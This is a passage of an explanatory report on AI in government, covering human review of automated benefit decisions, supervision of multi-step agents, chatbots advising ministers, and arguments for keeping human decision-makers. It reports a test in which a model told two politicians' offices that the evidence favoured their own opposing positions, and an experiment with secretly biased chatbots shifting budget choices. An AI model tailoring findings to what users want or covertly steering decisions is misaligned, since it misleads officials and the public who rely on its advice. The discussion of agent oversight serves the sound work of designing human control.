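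A reviewer still has to open the source. In the experiment with sources, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Explanations can also expose an error if they contradict themselves. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation, compared with 83% with a consistent one. But only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and better models may produce fewer inconsistent ones.

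### Second readers and planted errors

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the machine's errors. If a second reviewer also misses 30%, independently of the first, only 9% get past both. If the same summary misleads both, 30% still get through, for twice the work. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can exaggerate the quality of their work when they have all seen the same AI suggestions. The second reviewer should therefore start from the original documents, without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

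Group discussion isn't a proven safeguard either. The Colorado child protection trial had no comparison group of workers deciding alone, and in the study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews did no better than individuals. Asking each person to write down a view before the discussion would at least preserve a record of their disagreements.

An agency can test reviewers by adding cases with known errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this both to measure reviewers' performance and to keep them checking, but it reports no trial of the method in a public office. The case for the method rests partly on an older finding that people are poor at monitoring a system that is almost always right.

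Planting errors also takes less work than finding real ones. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, an agency has to recheck 5,000 claims to find about 100 real errors, but it can plant 100 over a few weeks. If reviewers catch 80 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If the agency plants only 20 and reviewers catch 16, the range is 56% to 94%.

A test that uses planted errors also needs sound cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. The test cases must look real without affecting a real claimant. Planted errors cover only mistakes that someone has thought of, so an office that had never considered false employer returns wouldn't test for them.

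### Minutes per case

The time available for review follows from the workload:

minutes per case = officers × working minutes ÷ cases

An officer who works seven hours a day has 14 minutes for each claim if he reviews 30 a day, and 4 minutes and 40 seconds if he reviews 90. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, he can check all 30 with an hour to spare. With 90, he can either check 35 properly and sign the other 55 unread, or give every claim less than half the time it needs. Checking all 90 properly would take about 2.6 officers.

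An agency that can't hire enough reviewers for all 90 claims should choose which 35 get a real review and record the rest as automated decisions. This is more honest than having someone sign all 90, and it lets claimants know when nobody has examined their case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the same rule to software, where an action doesn't belong in a queue for human approval if there is less time than a competent reviewer needs.

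More time doesn't guarantee better review. In Beck and colleagues' adjusted results, slower workers accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones.

### Supervising agents that take many steps

Agents make the problem of volume much worse. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues warn in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that agents can take several consequential actions before anyone notices. Agents also make many small discretionary choices, such as which facts to put in a summary.

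Suppose an agent handles 300 claims a day and takes 20 actions on each. The illustrative figures below show how differently four kinds of supervision scale.

| Supervision | Daily work | Minutes a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 6,000 actions at 30 seconds | 3,000 | Reviewers click without thinking, and see no action to question if the agent skips a step |
| Approve actions above a threshold | 120 actions at 4 minutes | 480 | Harm from actions wrongly classed as safe |
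| Check a random 5% of finished claims | 15 claims at 12 minutes | 180 | Most individual errors go through |
| Audit logs and outcomes each month | Two auditor-days a month | about 40 | Problems can run for weeks |

Approving every action would occupy seven officers and still wouldn't ensure a good decision. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, 18% of claims contain at least one error. In the warehouse claim, the agent might retrieve the employer's return, summarise it accurately and draft a lawful refusal, but never look for a letter from the claimant. Each of the three actions deserves approval on its own, so someone who reviews the whole claim is more likely to notice the omission.

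Random checks protect the service as a whole better than they protect any one claimant. If a new fault affects 2% of claims, a daily sample of 15 has a 26% chance of including an affected claim. Over ten working days, the chance of sampling at least one rises to 95%, but by then the agent has mishandled about 60 claims. Sampling therefore suits actions that the agency can easily reverse, such as requesting a duplicate payslip.

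Refusals, large payments and disclosures to other organisations should wait for human approval. Separate software should enforce this rule, because an agent that misunderstands a claim may also misjudge whether its next step is risky. Audits can look for patterns that neither approval nor sampling would reveal, such as longer delays for one group. A person also needs a tested way to stop the agent before more harm occurs.

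Approving a plan before the agent starts would take much less time, but Ghosh and colleagues' mixed results are a reason for caution. An agency also can't rely on published tests of agents to set its thresholds. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that combined realistic, connected public-sector tasks with measures of cost and fairness, so an agency will have to run trials on its own cases.

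### What to measure

Agencies often report how many recommendations their staff override, but that number alone is little evidence of how well staff review them. Suppose the machine gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. One officer overrides exactly those 20, and another overrides 20 claims at random. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves about 39, more than the 20 that would remain if nobody overrode anything. A low rate could mean an excellent machine or an inattentive reviewer, and a higher rate could mean careful review or needless interference.

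*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a better standard, which is whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An agency could measure this by having staff recheck a sample of decisions every month, as carefully as it would for a routing rule, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. It could supplement the sample with planted errors and with judgements that officers record before seeing the advice.

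| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Correct overrides | Wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrected ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Missed errors | Wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Harmful overrides | Right recommendations that the reviewer replaced with a wrong decision ÷ all right recommendations |
| Time per case | Median minutes, and the share of reviews shorter than a proper check |
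| Results by group | Each measure above, separately for each group of claimants |

The agency should calculate these figures separately for refusals and payments, because failing to catch a wrong refusal harms different people than failing to catch an overpayment. It should also check that correct overrides outnumber harmful ones, since otherwise review is adding errors.

Results for each group matter because human judgement can narrow or widen the gaps between groups. Lee and colleagues describe a study of call screeners in Allegheny County, whose decisions cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. They also cite early work on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

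An agency needs a larger sample to tell whether reviewers miss the machine's errors more often for a small group of claimants. If it rechecks 500 claims and the machine was wrong in 5% of them, it has 25 errors to study. A group that makes up a fifth of claimants would account for about five of those, which is too few to tell. The agency would have to sample that group more heavily or combine several months of rechecks, and until then it shouldn't report that it found no difference.

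## Can AI help make policy without taking over the choice of goals?

A benefits officer applies rules chosen by ministers and legislators, who have to decide what a policy is for. No document can prove that they chose the wrong goal the way a dismissal letter can prove that an officer was wrong to refuse a claim.

Suppose a minister has £6 million to help unemployed people find work. AI could help her department at every step, and could also influence the result without anyone noticing.

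| Step | What AI can do | How it can steer the result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Sort letters and news reports by topic | Problems that fit no topic drop out of sight |
| Gathering evidence | Find and summarise studies | Studies it can't retrieve don't count |
| Generating options | Propose programmes | The shortlist omits one she would have chosen |
| Forecasting effects | Estimate how many people will find work | The choice of outcome and period favours one programme |
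| Weighing values | Combine the effects into a score | The weights decide who matters most |
| Drafting | Write the regulations | A definition excludes some of the people she meant to help |
| Deciding | Recommend a programme | She approves it without seeing the earlier choices |

AI can also affect the agenda from outside government. Politicians use letters to judge what the public cares about. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes an experiment in which American legislators answered AI-written emails almost as often as human-written ones, with a difference of less than 2%.

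### A budget with more than one best answer

The minister asks for the most effective way to spend the money, and her staff compare three programmes. The figures are invented.

| Programme | Cost per person | People helped | Extra people in work | Extra months of work each | Total extra months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search advice | £500 | 12,000 | 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Retraining | £4,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 24 | 7,200 |
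| Supported jobs for people long out of work | £12,000 | 500 | 200 | 18 | 3,600 |

If "effective" means getting the most people into work, advice wins. If it means the most months of work, retraining wins. Supported jobs win if the minister gives each month of work for someone long out of work a weight *w*, compared with 1 for anyone else, and

3,600 × *w* > 7,200

which means that *w* is greater than 2. Better forecasts could change the number of months, but they can't tell her what *w* should be. A chatbot that simply answers "retraining" has set *w* below 2 for her, and every figure in its answer may be correct.

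In their 2026 guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh give a similar example about traffic. A chatbot asked for the "best" way to reduce congestion might recommend charging drivers because that is efficient, or expanding public transport because that serves all income levels. Both answers are defensible, but they serve different goals.

Testing a model's preferences doesn't remove the problem. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examined how four models divide social budgets for Spain and Germany and whether their implicit preferences fit the structure of European welfare states. A good fit would reassure only people who think those welfare states already divide the money fairly.

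The public can help set such weights. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its formula for allocating donated kidneys. The old formula considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics objected that it could be unfair to elderly people and ignored medical urgency. The new formula, which followed public consultations, weighed ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years.

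### What ministers ask chatbots

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) looked for evidence of how officials in Germany, Switzerland and Britain use chatbots to think about policy. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told a newspaper that he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He describes a problem, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. But when the researchers requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

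The British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle had asked ChatGPT as technology secretary, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. It then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that an AI tool had produced astonishing suggestions for a pension law, including specific wording. Marsh also mentions the American tariffs of April 2025, whose formula matched the one several chatbots gave for fixing trade deficits. He accepts that nobody can prove the American government got it from a chatbot.

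Human advisers influence ministers too. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* notes that the 1854 founding report of the British civil service expected officials to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" them. But ministers can usually ask a second adviser who thinks differently. This helps less if both advisers have consulted the same chatbot.

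Marsh and his colleague Michele Loi also tested how models respond to the kind of prompt an official might write. In one test, a model drafted replies to two politicians preparing for a hearing on AI regulation, and had to state which position the evidence better supported. It wrote that the evidence favoured strong regulation in its reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and caution in its reply to Merz's office. It reported medium confidence both times.

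Marsh attributes the reversal to switching the politician, but the two emails also differed in content. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, and Merz's office that it worried about the burden on firms. The name alone may not explain the reversal, but the test does show that a model can report opposite findings to people who want opposite findings, even when both ask it to be evidence-based. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model of politically tilted advice, in which better-informed users receive less of it. A minister is likely to consult a chatbot about a subject she doesn't know well, so she may be more exposed to such advice than a specialist.

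A second test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university economics institute and 0.58 when it came from the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model found it implausible that the foundation would argue this. That might be a reason to doubt the attribution, but not the argument. Many people would find an argument more convincing if it had persuaded a former opponent.

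*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports that a larger, preregistered study of five chat systems also found that ratings depended on the source, by amounts that varied with the content. Loi thinks models should sometimes consider the source, because it can be evidence when nobody can check a claim directly. He wants developers to state openly when models should do so.

These tests show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. Marsh notes that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that the researchers had to guess what prompts officials write because governments release so few of them.

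The sources a model retrieves can also steer its answer. Stanford APARC reports that in a test during Japan's February 2026 election, five models overwhelmingly advised voters with left-leaning views to support the Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could access. A department that gives its chatbot a library of approved reports may unintentionally cause a similar effect.

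### Does the advice change decisions?

The most relevant experiment used members of the public, not officials. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide leftover funds among four services. Participants proposed a split, received a chatbot's comments on it, exchanged at least three messages with the chatbot and then made a final split. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot, GPT-3.5, to be liberal or conservative, or had left it neutral.

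| Average change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The conservative chatbot would have moved about £8 million of a £100 million budget out of education and welfare. Participants who noticed the bias were not measurably less affected by it, though those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. Nearly half asked the chatbot for its opinion on the split, which means many treated it as an adviser rather than a reference work.

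A serving mayor has staff, voters and a party to answer to, and would probably be swayed less. The model was also old and deliberately biased. Evidence on real policymakers is scarce. According to the registration of a Sri Lankan trial, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, the effect of AI tools on policymakers' use of evidence "remains untested". The trial is due to run until January 2028. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker found that American legislators' AI-assisted speeches were wordier and less specific, but found no effect on their policy positions. That analysis is observational and covers what legislators said in public, which comes late in policymaking.

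Other studies of the public differ on how much AI changes political views. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said that talking to a language model had changed their views on American political issues. But a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found little change. The results may differ because people who ask for advice are more open to it than people who come across political messages in daily life. If so, a minister who consults a chatbot is more like the participants who played mayor than those in the field experiment.

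A change of mind isn't necessarily harmful. The shifts in *DeliberationBench* resembled those in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue after reading balanced material. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT moved 2,144 Americans towards the views of most academic economists, though less so when they had reason to think it was biased. Yet ChatGPT also treated the belief that rent control is beneficial as a "misconception", and whether a policy is beneficial depends partly on whose interests count. Telling readers that AI wrote something may not help them resist it, since *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that such labels didn't make policy messages less persuasive.

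### The Habermas Machine

Governments could also use AI to learn which goals citizens share. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes a language-model system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built for this at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

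Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to draft new statements, and the members vote again.

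Choosing how to count preferences also involves a value judgement. Suppose the system predicts that five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average (7.4 against 5.8), and four of the five prefer it. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose the second. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, so it would choose the first. With rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

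The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, with 439 participants, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their statements didn't go through a round of criticism.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the share of members on the larger side of a question and the share on the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points after the discussions. It didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Groups seemed to converge similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator at all. The machine took minority views into account. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a weight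 of 29% in its first statements, and that weight rose to 36% after criticism.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population, in three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused such shifts. But these sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on a statement that repeats it. Each group had at most five people discussing a question, and no government was waiting for the result.

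Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a system seeking approval from thousands of people might produce bland statements, and that nobody could easily tell whether it had invented some of the opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Residents could inspect every stage. But if one person at each table objects to a plan, the objection could get less weight in each round until the final statement leaves out a view held by 100 people.

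A government that uses AI to summarise a consultation can test the summary against human coding. Two people would each sort a random sample of responses by theme without seeing the AI's version, and the government would compare how often the AI disagrees with them to how often they disagree with each other. It should compare individual responses as well as totals. If 400 people raise an issue and the software misses 100 of them but wrongly adds 100 others, the total will still be 400.

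Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to be steered towards consensus. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. *Habermolt* (2026) goes beyond mediation to explore AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes time. Busy people could then take part, but someone who sends a representative has less chance to hear an argument that would have changed their mind.

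### Analyst, mediator or minister

When an AI works as an analyst for elected politicians, they keep control of the goal only if they choose it before they see the answer. Helming and Marsh recommend that staff first list, without AI, whose interests are at stake and what the trade-offs are. A named person then asks the chatbot the same question for different audiences and with different sources, and records what they accepted from it and why. A second person checks the record. For the employment budget, the minister would decide how much extra weight to give people long out of work before learning which programme that favours.

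When the department repeats the question using different versions of the prompt, every shortlist might leave out supported jobs. The answers would then agree, and nobody would notice the omission. The department also needs to ask people outside the process, such as those who run employment programmes, what is missing.

AI mediation is more useful when people disagree about the goal. A citizens' group could use it to discuss how much priority to give people long out of work, and an elected minister could then accept the group's answer or explain why not. The organisers would still influence the result through the question, the choice of participants and the counting rule, so they should publish all three in advance.

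Albania has gone furthest by giving an AI system, Diella, a formal office. Diella began as a chatbot that the National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025 the government made it a "minister" charged with fighting corruption in public procurement. A year later, Prime Minister Edi Rama told the United Nations that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

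By then, investigators were examining an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that had developed Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations don't show that Diella has evaluated any bid wrongly. But although the software can't take a bribe, the people who choose its data, write its instructions and decide which contracts it processes can be bribed.

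Procurement also involves choosing goals. Suppose one company offers to build a cheaper road and another a more durable one. A system that gives price 70% of the marks may pick the cheaper road, while one that gives it 50% may pick the more durable one. Someone has to set that percentage, and calling the software a minister makes it harder to see who did. Albania could address this by publishing the weights for each contract and naming the official who approved them, whether or not the software held an office.

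## Should some decisions stay human even if a machine is more accurate?

Suppose a benefits agency's software made fewer mistakes than its officials on every kind of claim, but claimants still wanted an official to decide. Anyone who wanted to keep officials in that role would need an argument other than accuracy. There are several, but most are based on people's need for reasons for a decision, a way to appeal it, or political control over the software. If people had those things, a machine could decide without conflicting with those arguments.

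### The case for letting the machine decide

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) cites a study of the fifteen most active judges in one US Social Security office, who rule on claims such as disability benefits. Some judges granted fewer than 10% of their claims and others more than 90%. Unless their claimants differed enormously, a person's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the claim. A fixed statistical model would treat identical files identically, but a language model might not, so an agency would have to test it for consistency.

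Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning can make government more accurate and efficient and reduce human bias. Coglianese adds a democratic argument. Legislators rely on thousands of officials to carry out a law, and some will shirk, misread it or serve their own interests. Software is built to meet whatever goal its designers set. Designers have to state that goal precisely, which might push legislators to write clearer laws.

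Human decisions can be opaque too. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that a criminal court may baffle an untrained defendant as much as an algorithm would. Police officers often stop people on the street without giving a reason, and the US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explanation. Huq warns that adding human judgement can also make results worse. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, based on sound data and compatible with due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail for later work.

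Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the inference that machines must be better because human judgement is so flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The disability figures show that the office needed to change something, but not that any particular program would do a judge's whole job better.

### Reasons that a person can dispute

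The warehouse claimant knows what to challenge if her letter cites her employer's return, which records that she resigned, but not if it gives only an 87% probability that she is ineligible.

Coglianese thinks a general explanation would usually satisfy American administrative law. The agency would describe the type of algorithm and its objective, and show that the algorithm meets that objective at least as well as the existing process. He compares this to fining a food company for storing food too warm. The inspector has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works.

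The comparison is weaker for benefit claims. The company can check the temperature with another thermometer, but no instrument measures whether the claimant resigned, so she needs to know which facts and which rule the agency relied on. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests that an institution that can't explain every output could offer published principles for what the system will and won't do, short plain-language letters for serious decisions, and a predictable way to get a second look.

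Language models can write such letters easily, but the official who signs one may not have done the reasoning in it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A generative AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a result. A human referee would sign the ruling or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement. Nobody can read a long transcript in five minutes, so some referees would sign reasons they had not checked. They would also find it less trouble to agree with the tool than to disagree, as in the Polish job centres.

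The duty to give reasons rules out unexplained decisions, whoever makes them, but it doesn't rule out machine decisions. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, and that right doesn't rule out machine decisions either.

Huq doubts that individual human review reduces errors overall, because people with bad claims will appeal as well as people with good ones. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of the 50 appeal, and officials correctly reverse 30 of those refusals. If 160 of the other 950 appeal and officials wrongly pay a tenth of them, total errors fall from 50 to 36. If 400 of the 950 appeal and a tenth succeed, total errors rise to 60. Even then, the appeals do more good than harm if a wrong refusal is twice as harmful as a wrong payment.

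He would rather spend the money on audits and better data. But auditors may never think to check for false employer returns, while the claimant already knows that her employer's return is false. An agency can use her appeal to find other people with the same problem, which the Australian department failed to do when tribunals rejected income averaging.

### Power that leads back to elected people

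Voters can hold a government responsible for a decision only if somebody can trace it to a person who answers for it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials follow rules and keep records, superiors answer for them, and the chain of responsibility ends with elected politicians. This chain works because people fear losing their jobs, reputations or liberty. An agency can delete or retrain a program, but this doesn't deter the program as punishment deters a person, because its operators can change how it responds to any penalty.

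Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people assign it to something that cannot bear it, as when an office tells a claimant that the computer decided. They propose three rules to prevent this:

1. Keep clear and fair lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. Make sure the people who use a system can verify that its outputs are correct and appropriate.
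3. Introduce AI only where it harms neither legitimacy, by which they mean faithfully carrying out the law, nor stewardship, which means keeping the state stable over the long term.

Under the first rule, the accountable person needs the freedom to decide as well as consequences for deciding badly. Someone who faces the consequences without that freedom is what Elish called a "moral crumple zone". Officials can meet the second rule without understanding a model's inner workings. For example, if software lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the list against the documents. Checking is harder for a disability claim, where verifying a judgment about whether someone can work may take as long as making that judgment from the start.

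The third rule exposes a disagreement with Coglianese, because the obedience he values in software can be dangerous. Suppose a minister unlawfully orders an agency to refuse every claimant with a foreign surname. Among 500 officials, some would object, delay or tell a journalist, whereas software could apply the order to every file that afternoon. Schmitz and Bryson therefore want to preserve a variety of moral outlooks among officials. They also warn against depending on one supplier, which could go bankrupt or withdraw the product.

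But varied outlooks may also be part of why one judge grants 10% of claims and another 90%. Schmitz and Bryson think most agencies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without losing in the other. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and they give no measure of stewardship that an agency could use to tell when it had gone too far. Their framework permits machine decisions as long as people who answer to elected politicians can check and correct the system.

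### Being heard as an individual

One version of this argument is about evidence. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner is out and believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's colour at that moment.

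The difference between being accurate and having evidence about the individual matters when the state punishes people for something they did. If nine in ten cars on a street overstay, a council that fined every car would be right 90% of the time. But drivers would gain nothing by leaving on time, and those who did could fairly complain that the council had no evidence against them. Photographing each car would meet this objection, and a machine can take and read the photographs. The objection also applies to an official who relies only on statistics about drivers.

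The other version is about being listened to. Huq doubts that a human decision always shows more respect. A hurried official may be dismissive or hostile, and someone ashamed of claiming welfare may prefer impersonal software. Coglianese thinks people need human contact when the stakes are high, and proposes a "right to human empathy" in place of a right to a human decision. Software would decide, and staff would use the time it saved to listen and help. According to one study he quotes, US federal employees spend only about 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

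His proposal would give the claimant little more than a kinder refusal if the sympathetic official could not act on what she told him. Huq replies that new facts are often irrelevant because many laws, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, are closed rules that leave nothing to weigh. That is true of a driver's reasons for hurrying, but it would matter if someone had cloned her number plate. To be heard, a person needs someone who can add such a fact to the file and have the case decided again, though a machine could still make the new decision.

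### Mercy and exceptions

Sometimes the law clearly applies, but a decent official would still not enforce it. For example, a driver may overstay at a parking meter because her passenger has had a heart attack. Legislators can write an exception for medical emergencies, and software can apply it, but legislators can't foresee every case that deserves an exception.

Huq argues that mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy. This doesn't seem to follow. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but can still reasonably expect that someone with the power to grant one will read the petition.

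A current language model could read the petitions and pick out the most sympathetic ones, which Huq had no reason to assume in 2020. But setting the law aside also requires authority. A program that waived the rule for thousands of drivers would in effect change it without anyone voting on the change.

Officials who can be merciful can also play favourites, as the longer sentences for black defendants in Virginia suggest. A government could let officials reduce a penalty but never increase it, require a written reason for each reduction, and publish the results for each group. Some people would still get mercy that others in the same position did not, but the public could see the pattern. The argument from mercy therefore requires a person who can make exceptions, but that person need not decide the ordinary cases.

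### Rule by systems that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to describe a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He does not mean that machines seize power. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces people's participation in and understanding of public procedures, and legitimate procedures must allow both. He adapts the argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who objected to rule by experts on the ground that a government must justify its procedures with reasons that people can understand, even if the experts know best.

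Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an illustration. An algorithm puts each new item wherever there is space, so different products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that governments will gradually reach a similar position by adopting one useful system after another. Unlike Coglianese, he thinks a general explanation isn't enough, and that citizens who know a tax program picks out likely evaders must also be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses.

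He doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle these systems, which may catch more tax evasion and could treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts the usual remedies. A human reviewer may not understand the system, or may depend on experts who do, which gives the experts the power. Citizens with their own AI assistants would depend on the people who built the assistants, and might simply do as the assistants advised.

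Many applicants now have AI assistants. An assistant that finds a false entry in a claimant's file helps her take part in the decision, but one that sends an appeal she hasn't read does little to involve her.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of people's rights and of the duties owed to them. Volkov adds that these standards may apply with less force to algorithms than to human rulers. This does little to excuse a benefits agency, because the officials who adopted the software still have their duties. But it gives critics a reason to name the duty that an opaque system breaches, such as the duty to give a claimant reasons she can dispute.

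Danaher's argument goes further than the others because giving reasons and allowing appeals for each decision wouldn't answer it. A government could explain each of thirty systems separately and still leave nobody able to work out how they combine to determine a family's income. To fix that, the government would have to simplify the systems or limit how many of them feed into one another, even if that made them somewhat less accurate.

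### The agency of the person being judged

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the AI and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. The criticism is fair, because a public body can measure how often reviewers catch errors without learning whether claimants can understand, question or influence a decision. But Ji's argument is conceptual and mostly concerns life choices such as careers. It doesn't show that oversight in practice protects officials' agency more than claimants'.

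Ji also questions whether an appeal is enough. Suppose a job centre's software recommends warehouse work to an unemployed woman because people with her record find it quickly. An officer reviews the recommendation, and the woman accepts it. She could have refused, but she never learns that she also qualified for a nursing course. Ji calls this the "illusion of opting", an appearance of meaningful choice that hides how little chance a person had to form and test her own aims. An appeal wouldn't help, because she has no decision to complain about. Ji wants such systems to make clear what they can't predict, suit people's circumstances, and help people return to alternatives they lost if the advice turns out badly. The job centre could show her every programme she qualifies for and let her take the nursing course later.

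Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes that the law protect human agency before, after and above the loop as well. In the warehouse case, the agency could have sent the claimant her employer's return before deciding her claim, which would probably have prevented the wrong refusal even if no official had looked at it. After the decision she could appeal, and an elected body could have the power to withdraw the system.

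### What people accept and what they have reason to accept

Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. This is perceived legitimacy, which can differ from whether people have good reason to accept a decision. A chatbot that made people feel heard after their claims were refused might raise perceived legitimacy without correcting any wrong refusals.

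People may reject a machine even when it is more accurate. Huq recounts that in 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. People made the choices instead, and the city found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Other evidence on public attitudes is less direct. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care may also involve a human doctor. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese reports that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. Customers who have disputes may use eBay more to begin with, and shoppers, unlike benefit claimants, can go elsewhere.

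Research on procedural justice, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, suggests that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when officials explain them and treat people with respect. Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence that such treatment makes people more likely to obey the law. These findings don't show how people react when a more accurate machine refuses them something they need. Researchers could test this by giving people the same refusal and randomly varying who made it, whether it came with reasons and whether they could appeal, though this would measure only how legitimate people think the decision is.

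Public opinion can still help create a legal right. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right that rested on support alone would be fragile because opinion could change. The Regulatory Review essay predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions.

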